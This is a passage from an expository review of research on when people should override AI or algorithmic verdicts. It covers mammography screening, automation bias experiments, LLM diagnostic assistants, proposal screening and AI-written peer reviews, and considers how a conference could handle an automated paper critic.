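In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites that added software to this process between 2021 and 2023. If the software has rated a scan highly suspicious but the radiologist calls it normal after reading it, the software then shows a warning and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist must accept or reject the warning.

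| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Women whose scans were read with the software | 260,739 |
| Scans the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Warnings shown | 2,233 |
| Warnings accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled for tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists who accepted a warning changed their minds, and about one in five accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, 204 in total. Eisemann and colleagues count all of these as cancers the programme would otherwise have missed. However, 61 were very early growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have harmed the woman.

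Radiologists overrode the other 1,156 warnings, and when the study appeared nobody yet knew how good those decisions were. A woman whose radiologist rejects the warning may go home without further tests. If cancer was as common in this group as among the accepted warnings, the radiologists rejected correct warnings about roughly 220 cancers. If they were good at recognising false alarms, they rejected very few correct warnings and spared hundreds of women a frightening recall. The researchers planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

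The programme as a whole found more cancers with the software (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it) and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, so this was not a randomised trial. Some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal, and the researchers had to correct for that statistically. They could do so because the software had also scored the scans in the comparison group, without showing anyone the results.

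Radiologists also disagreed with the software about some scans it tagged as normal, sending 8,032 of the 154,891 to a meeting of colleagues. Doctors recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer, compared with about six across all the scans read with the software. Not all of these disagreements were deliberate overrides, because the second reader sometimes used ordinary software and never saw the tag.

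The twenty women whose cancers the human check found would probably say it was worthwhile. If the programme had accepted every normal tag, radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, recalls would have been 15% below the comparison group, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above it, instead of 17.6%. Whether to keep the check therefore depends on what else radiologists could do with the time and how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer.

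### Can people tell apart cases that look identical to the algorithm?

A person can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) test for such knowledge in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* by checking whether people can distinguish between cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart.

One study tested whether doctors use information that a formula lacks, looking at 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a formula based on nine facts about them. Two patients with the same nine facts get the same score, and any other formula built on those facts would also score them alike. If doctors still tend to admit the patient who later develops complications and send the other one home, they must be using something else,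 such as how the patient looks.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients and sorted the rest into 669 groups, each made up of patients with identical facts. Doctors seemed to be adding information, but most groups had too few people to show which patients benefited. The researchers then grouped patients by total score alone. At most scores, including those just above and below the point where guidelines recommend admission, doctors' decisions still predicted which patients would do badly. This is weaker evidence that doctors added information, because they may only have weighed the nine facts better than the formula does.

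Their compromise is to group cases that no algorithm in some chosen family can separate. Let X be the data, Y the outcome, and f any algorithm in the family. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every f,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Within the group, in other words, the algorithms' predictions have almost nothing to do with what happens. With a family of simple decision trees, more than 5,000 patient profiles collapsed into seven groups, and the doctors' judgement still added information.

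Passing this test is not enough to justify an override. The reviewer who rescued 15 of the 100 look-alike papers, including 5 of the 20 good ones, made the results worse, but she would still pass because the covariance between her verdicts and the truth is 0.05 − (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.02.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a better use for a reviewer's knowledge than letting her override the algorithm. They group cases that a family of algorithms can't tell apart, then fit a formula to each group that takes the reviewer's verdict as an input. They prove that within each group, the formula's average squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the family by at least 4Cov² − 2α, where Cov is the covariance between the verdict and the outcome, and 2α allows for imperfect grouping. If the verdicts carry no information about the outcome,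 the formula ignores them.

For the 100 papers, the formula would give each of the 15 she liked a 33% chance of being good and each of the rest an 18% chance. The critic alone would give all of them 20%. Her opinion changes a decision only when a false rejection is between 2 and about 4.7 times as bad as a false pass, because the minimum chance of being good that a paper needs to pass then lies between 18% and 33%.

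On one chest X-ray task, Alur and colleagues found that algorithms outperformed doctors on average, but doctors' opinions could still improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. Doctors' opinions also helped considerably when several algorithms agreed. This is a concern for any rule, such as the Spanish foundation's, that treats agreement among models as a sign of safety, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

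People also leave a lot of information unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker would do if given a particular clue on top of the person's own answer. In the experiment it analyzes, people judged whether videos were fake, then saw the prediction of a program that was right 65% of the time. A flickering face was the clue people wasted most, and the program used it well. Seeing the program's prediction only partly made up for this. So a reviewer who has both the critic's verdict and the full file may still miss what the critic picked up.

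### What the average experiment shows

Field studies of overrides are few, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision.

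The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same screen layout and an AI that was equally accurate on each task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
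| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The same problem appears in studies of generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that only older software had the problem. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Their new paper, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested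 the AI by itself, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

The shortfall was smaller where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer data show only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. A chair who supplies one fact about her subfield is doing a different part of the task from the critic, while a chair who reads the whole paper and gives a second verdict is repeating the critic's part.

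Some experiments do find that people working with an AI outperform the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People even improved on questions that GPT-4o could not answer by itself, so they weren't merely copying. But they used the AI as a helper while solving a problem, which is quite different from ruling on its finished verdict. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, then as critics improve, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy on more tasks, unless the person has facts that the critic lacks.

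These averages are weaker evidence about overrides than they seem. A person working with AI can do worse than the AI alone by overruling it when it is right, or worse than they would alone by deferring to it when it is wrong. Also, people in most of the experiments worked with AI on every case, whereas a reviewer may see only the cases that fail an automated minimum standard.

### Choosing which overrides to allow

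In these studies, the best predictor of whether an override helped or harmed was whether the reviewer had information that the tool lacked. The hotline workers could see values that the tool had lost, and the emergency doctors could see the patient. But having such information isn't enough. The bail judges all received the same kind of report, and most of them would have made better decisions if they had disregarded the information that the algorithm didn't use.

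Restricting overrides to good reviewers is hard because identifying them takes a long time. Suppose a chair's rescues are right 60% of the time. A conference would need to follow about 190 of her rescues to have a good chance of distinguishing her from someone who is right half the time. At ten a year, that would take 19 years. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify which ones.

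Counting overrides is quick but can mislead. In the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions got worse results, so a cap on overrides might have helped. In the bail study, the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a cap would have restricted the best judges as well as the worst. Hoffman and colleagues raise a similar concern about the managers in their hiring study, some of whom may have had useful knowledge.

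Judging the reasons that chairs record is more practical. Fifty chairs making ten rescues each produce 500 a year, so a common reason could reach 190 cases within a year or two. The conference can then let any chair rescue a paper for a reason that has held up. If papers rescued because they "seemed promising" mostly fail, it can stop accepting that reason. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their survey, that courts might teach judges which facts outside the algorithm deserve attention, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

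## Do people notice when the critic is wrong?

A conference can judge a chair's reasons for overruling the critic only when she overrules it. If she reads the critic's claim that a proof skips a step and then finds the proof unconvincing, there is no override to examine, and nobody can tell whether she would have accepted the proof if she had read it before the claim. Researchers have to control the critic's verdicts to measure this kind of automation bias.

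### Planting wrong verdicts

In the usual experiment, researchers attach advice, some of it deliberately wrong, to cases with known answers. They then compare how often people answer correctly when the advice is right, when it is wrong and, in some designs, when there is none.

Let e be the share of verdicts that are wrong. Let r be a reviewer's accuracy when the verdict is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy with the critic is then

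(1 − e)r + ew.

If her accuracy alone would be u, the critic helps her only when

e < (r − u)/(r − w).

So the more a wrong verdict misleads her, the fewer wrong verdicts she can afford to see.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the full figures for the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues mentioned earlier. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

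| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the planted cases wrong. Suppose an inexperienced reader would rate 70% of scans correctly alone (an invented figure). Given such a fall, the formula shows that the suggestions would make her more accurate only if fewer than about one in six were wrong.

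The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI product. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, explains why researchers do this. Its researchers wanted to set the size and direction of the bias in each recommendation, which they couldn't do with a real system. They accept that people might respond differently to real AI, especially in how much it persuades them.

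The mammogram experiment has the same limits. Almost a third of its test suggestions were wrong, far more than in software that hospitals use, and no patient's health depended on the readings. If real software erred in 2% of cases and misled inexperienced readers just as badly, they would get about 1.2 fewer ratings right in every 100 than with software that never erred. But real software's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, and readers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them.

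The problem also occurs with human advice. The same review describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. A conference that asks a second chair to check the first should therefore hide both the first chair's verdict and the critic's from the second chair.

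### Doctors working with language models

Newer experiments use working language models, which make their own mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, the doctor could see suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three about 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. Doctors had no reference materials in the consultations without the assistant, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller.

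The assistant also ran unseen during the other 120 consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same diagnosis without its help.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor agreed after seeing it | Doctor agreed without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

The last column shows that doctors who never saw the wrong suggestions made the same mistakes 40% of the time, presumably because some cases misled both people and software. So we can't attribute all 29 matches with a wrong suggestion to automation bias.

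It is fairer to ask how many disagreements the advice removed. If a share b of people agree with a verdict they haven't seen, and a share s agree with one they have, that proportion is

(s − b)/(1 − b),

assuming that the verdict never pushes anyone the other way. Here it is about 50% for right suggestions and 28% for wrong ones, so the doctors had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The second figure is very rough, since the difference between 57% and 40% could be chance. One of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

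A cardiology study had more encouraging final results but provides less evidence about whether doctors notice errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE and another without it. Subspecialists who didn't know which was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

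O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify AMIE's hallucinations, meaning statements the model made up. Their data can't establish this, because they counted only the hallucinations that the cardiologists reported. The cardiologists reported significant ones in 6.5% of cases, but the study doesn't show how many they missed. To measure the share they caught, somebody else would have to list every error in AMIE's drafts.

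Reviewers caught some errors because they had information the critics lacked. AMIE compared two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping and concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, but AMIE had no access to the test dates. Child-welfare hotline workers similarly noticed faulty scores by opening the original records.

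### Do written reasons help?

A critic that gives reasons seems easier to check than one that returns only "fail". Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

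| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

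The radiologists who saw a ranked list were the most likely to give GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong. This is surprising because doctors commonly list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. However, some of these radiologists might have made the same mistake alone, as the family doctors often did, and GPT-4 was wrong on a different set of cases in each of the three formats.

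The success of step-by-step reasoning is also hard to interpret, since the radiologists who saw it got better advice. Its advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. But on cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss a real benefit.

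Earlier experiments were less favourable to explanations. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) summarises work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that simple explanations generally made people trust an AI system more than it deserved, which made their joint decisions worse. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan. It would take a different test to find out whether explanations also help with a less precise question, such as whether a proposal is good enough to review.

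### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs funding competitions for social ventures. Its staff first screen out submissions that fall below a minimum standard, usually about half. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment on this stage, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They drew 48 submissions at random from the 531 entered in a 2024 competition on health equity, and asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to pass or fail them. The experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and the community screeners were mostly business students.

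GPT-4 had already judged each submission on five criteria. Three factual criteria covered whether the venture had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question and relied on technology. The other two required judgement about whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on. The researchers chose a pass mark that would fail more than half of the submissions, and GPT-4 failed 28.

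Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict with around 200 words of written reasons. Everyone could read the full application, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes. Reading the reasons would take about a third of that time.

AI advice made the screeners stricter. They passed 68% of submissions when they worked alone, 62% when they saw the AI's verdict and 57% when they also saw its reasons. The overall effect was about the same for experts and non-experts. MIT Solve normally removes about half of submissions at this stage, so the stricter screening brought the pass rate closer to its usual level and was not in itself a mistake.

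| GPT-4's verdict | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed with verdict alone | Agreed with verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made screeners more willing to fail a submission on a matter of judgement, by about 12 percentage points, but made no detectable difference to how often they accepted the critic's passes or factual failures. A screener can check for herself whether a submission includes a prototype. It is harder to check whether an idea is good enough, so she can end up adopting the critic's opinion when it is fluently written.

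The extra deference did not improve decisions. When outside judges rated the submissions, screeners who saw only verdicts had selected better ones than screeners who also saw reasons. Accounts of the study differ on whether verdicts with reasons were better than no advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both kinds of advice beat unaided screening. Wright (2026) writes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers have since concluded that only verdicts without reasons improved decisions, and that reasons substantially increased false rejections.

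Some screeners did use the reasons critically. Those who clicked around more in an application were more likely to overrule a factual failure if they had seen GPT-4's reasons for it. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, since screeners who already doubt a verdict have more reason to look around.

This kind of deference weakens the case for rescue at a conference. In the first invented example, the critic fails 60 good papers, and a chair who judges independently rescues 48 of them. If she reads the verdict first and therefore rescues only half as many, false rejections rise from 12 to 36. She also rescues fewer poor papers, so false passes fall from 252 to 196. The conference has in effect moved towards letting the critic decide, although nobody chose this.

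### Harsh verdicts and lenient ones

At first sight, the MIT Solve figures suggest that people check a rejection less carefully than an approval, even though a rejection affects the person judged more. GPT-4's advice to fail changed 20% to 32% of decisions, while its advice to pass changed only 10%. The researchers describe the screeners as especially compliant with rejections.

Much of that difference arises because screeners already agreed with most of the passes, so fewer of them could change their minds. The earlier formula allows for this:

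| GPT-4's verdict | Disagreements removed by verdict alone | Disagreements removed by verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 47% | 47% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 56% | 48% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 27% | 42% |

On this measure, screeners gave up objections to passes about as readily as objections to factual failures. They resisted failures on matters of judgement more, but written reasons removed most of that resistance. In interviews, screeners said they tend to give a submission the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear ground for rejecting it, which may explain why they resisted judgement-based failures most.

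Lenient verdicts can mislead people badly in other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten NHS readers examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. Researchers had chosen scans on which the software made unusually many errors. On cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. They apparently took the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. The hotline workers caught falsely reassuring scores, which were too low, more reliably than scores that were too high, but they could hear the call for themselves.

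An institution can also overlook a lenient critic for years. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its warnings were false alarms. Doctors could dismiss a false alarm at the bedside, but they had no way to see the pattern of missed cases because each doctor saw patients one at a time.

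When a critic screens papers against a minimum standard, people normally check only the papers it fails, so the ones it wrongly passes go on to the full reviewers. Those reviewers are more likely to catch the mistake if they don't see the critic's report. They will still know that the paper passed, but they won't know which parts the critic found sound.

### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers in the same experiments also made the opposite error, departing from correct advice. In the mammogram study, radiologists still misrated about a fifth of the scans when the suggested rating was correct. The family doctors' first diagnosis differed from a correct suggestion in 16 of 89 consultations. The same person can make both errors, and efforts to reduce either one may worsen the other.

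*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but they didn't test this. The physicians had to question GPT-4 themselves, so some may have asked poor questions and never seen the better answer.

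Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them ten cents for each correct decision. Some saw only the application, while others also saw a model's estimate of the applicant's risk. The specialists' own judgment added no predictive information beyond the model's score, so on average they were less accurate when they departed from it. Yet seeing the exact score made them only about two percentage points more accurate.

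Male and female specialists were about equally accurate without the score, but the men gained nearly four times as much from it. Less experienced specialists were less accurate without the score and gained more from it. In interviews, senior lenders said that staff found such tools hard to use and easily overrode them.

It isn't clear that this is algorithm aversion, because the loan specialists may give too little weight to anyone's advice. The physicians who received the same wrong advice under two labels didn't discount it much more when it seemed to come from a machine. Ignoring a tool isn't always a sign of aversion either, since doctors who dismiss drug alerts may have learned that most are irrelevant. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling chairs that the critic is an adviser like any other won't help if they underweight all advice, but changing how they see its verdict might.

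### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest proposal is to have the chair record her own judgement before she sees the critic's. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. Participants in the later study informally noted the same thing. Several of the MIT Solve screeners also asked to judge first.

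German breast screening already works roughly this way, since the software shows its warning only after the radiologist has called a scan normal. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method for supervising medical trainees in which they state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's, but it reports no test of whether this reduces errors.

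Recording a chair's first judgement as well as her final one also lets the conference measure how often chairs change their minds after reading the critic's report, and whether the papers they changed their minds about did well in full review. It can't get this data otherwise. But chairs have to read every failed paper properly, and a chair who has committed herself may cling to her first view. That would reduce automation bias but make her more likely to ignore good advice.

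Judging first doesn't make the two opinions independent either. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports an MIT finding that people can mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a chair thinks a paper is equally likely to be good or poor. She then finds a kind of gap in the proof that is three times as common in poor papers as in good ones, so the chance that the paper is good falls to 25%. The critic has flagged the same gap. If she counts its verdict as new evidence of equal strength, she will lower the chance again, to 10%.

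That mistake can change the decision. If a false rejection is four times as bad as a false pass, the chair should pass any paper with more than a 20% chance of deserving it. If the correct estimate is 25% but her mistake lowers it to 10%, she will reject a paper she should have passed. A critic's report can help prevent this by citing the passages behind its verdict, so that she can check whether the verdict rests on anything she hadn't already noticed.

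### Keeping reviewers alert to rare errors

Better critics create a different problem. Dell'Acqua's economic model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows that as an AI system improves, the people working with it have less reason to make an effort, so a more accurate system can produce worse joint decisions than a less accurate one. In related work reported in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations may have to pay more to motivate overseers as failures become rarer.

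Suppose a critic fails 1,000 papers and only 10 are good. A chair who confirms every failure without reading the papers will be right 99% of the time. The conference could add 90 good papers with false failure reports, so that about 9% of the failures she reviews are wrong. If she overturned 54 of those 90, the conference could estimate that she catches between about 50% and 70% of such errors. It would have to remove the planted papers afterwards and allow for the time she spent on them.

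Planted errors are a sound way to measure attention, but they don't necessarily improve it. In the second part of the mammogram experiment, almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced readers still misrated four out of five of the scans with wrong suggestions. Chairs would probably need to be told which planted errors they had missed. The errors should also resemble the critic's real ones, or chairs may just learn to recognise fakes.

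### Showing a coarser score

Dreyfuss and Hoong told some loan specialists only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%, instead of showing them the exact score. Those given the 50% threshold were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and six points more accurate than those who saw no score. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

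Hiding a model's exact score can help specialists who give the score too little weight. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, so approving the loan is the better choice. A specialist who sees the number may think 60% is too low and wrongly refuse. If she knows only that the chance is above 50%, she can't tell this applicant from one at 95%, and she is more likely to approve both.

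The best threshold is roughly the point at which someone relying on the score alone would switch decisions. In the experiment this was 50%, because both errors were equally bad. For a grant funder whose false rejections are nine times as bad as its false passes, it would be 10%, the same threshold as for rescue. Using a model of past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a threshold to suit each specialist would produce a further gain of 2.5 points.

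This is the best-tested remedy for ignoring good advice, but it suits only some reviewers. The loan specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, so deferring to it more could only help them on average. An area chair with private information needs to know how close the verdict was. If the critic gives a paper a 45% chance of being good, one fact about her subfield may justify overruling a "fail". If it gives the paper a 2% chance, the same fact may not be enough. She can't distinguish these cases if she sees only the verdict.

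### Training and practice without the tool

Training is the remedy institutions turn to most readily, but the evidence for it is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group received a language model's ordinary suggestions on six cases. The other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm from these errors, only that it didn't eliminate it. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias, but a general course may not be enough to prevent it.

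Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that training people to avoid biases in judgement mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. Subject knowledge did help in a skin-cancer study described by Zewe (2026) in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, where non-experts deferred to wrong AI advice while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. The MIT Solve experts had no such advantage over students. Perhaps doctors learn from years of looking at skin what a dangerous mole looks like, while even experienced reviewers lack an equally clear picture of a promising venture.

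Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* found one direct study of this. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using software that spots growths during colonoscopies. Researchers looked only at procedures the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season, rather than the software, may explain the decline, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

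The Polish figures give some reason to doubt that a little regular practice without the tool is enough to protect doctors' skill. In the three months after the software arrived, the doctors performed 648 procedures without it, about 34 each. If their skill really declined, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

Trainees who rely on AI from the start may never learn to reason without it, a further risk that Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". A conference could have new chairs judge papers without the critic for their first year, and then withhold the critic from a random share of every chair's papers. Nobody has shown that this preserves judgement, but the conference could check by comparing chairs' verdicts on those papers with the results of full review. If the two agreed less and less, it would know that the chairs' skill, or the standard they were applying, had changed.

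## Who reviews research better, people or AI?

Keeping chairs in practice is worthwhile only if their judgement adds something to the automated critic's. Several tests since late 2025 have compared AI and human reviews of research papers, and AI now often writes the more useful review. It is much less clear that AI is better at deciding which papers to stop, because few of the tests measured this, and those that did treated editors' decisions as the right answer.

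### An AI review for every paper

The largest test took place in autumn 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI review was labelled as such and gave no score or recommendation, so it could inform a rejection but not cause one by itself.

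The system read each paper in five stages, looking for faults in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims and misreadings, and revised it. A second program checked the result, and a person inspected the most serious concerns. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

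Biswas and colleagues tested whether the stages helped by having a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review had found the planted flaw.

| Where the flaw was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
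| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

A test that gives a model one simple prompt can therefore understate AI's abilities. Even the full system missed more than half the flaws in significance, including some it had noticed earlier but left out of the final review. Nobody asked people to look for the same flaws, so these figures can't show who is better at finding them.

The conference's survey does compare the two. Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. These are the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

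| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | Better by 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
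| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

Respondents chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors may also resent human reviewers who recommended rejection, while the AI reviews made no recommendation. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews harshly, this imbalance alone would make the human reviews look worse in the combined figures.

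The committee members' answers about what each side missed are more useful for deciding who should overrule whom. Of those who rated an AI review, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. These answers suggest that a conference relying only on people or only on AI would regularly miss things.

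Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The problems it found may have been mostly too small to matter, or reviewers may have made up their minds and ignored good advice, as the loan specialists did with their risk scores.

### Paid experts against Claude

Conference reviewers are busy volunteers, so outperforming them is a fairly weak test. King and Worthington (2026) set a harder one in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 academics who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

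Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, once with only the paper and the instructions that the human reviewers received, and once with a purpose-written prompt and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it regardless of which review came first (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

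King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in each area, such as methods or use of sources. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human ones in the same style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. This makes it less likely that the AI judge simply preferred AI prose. Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs, without knowing that AI was involved, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, which is strong agreement but covers only ten papers.

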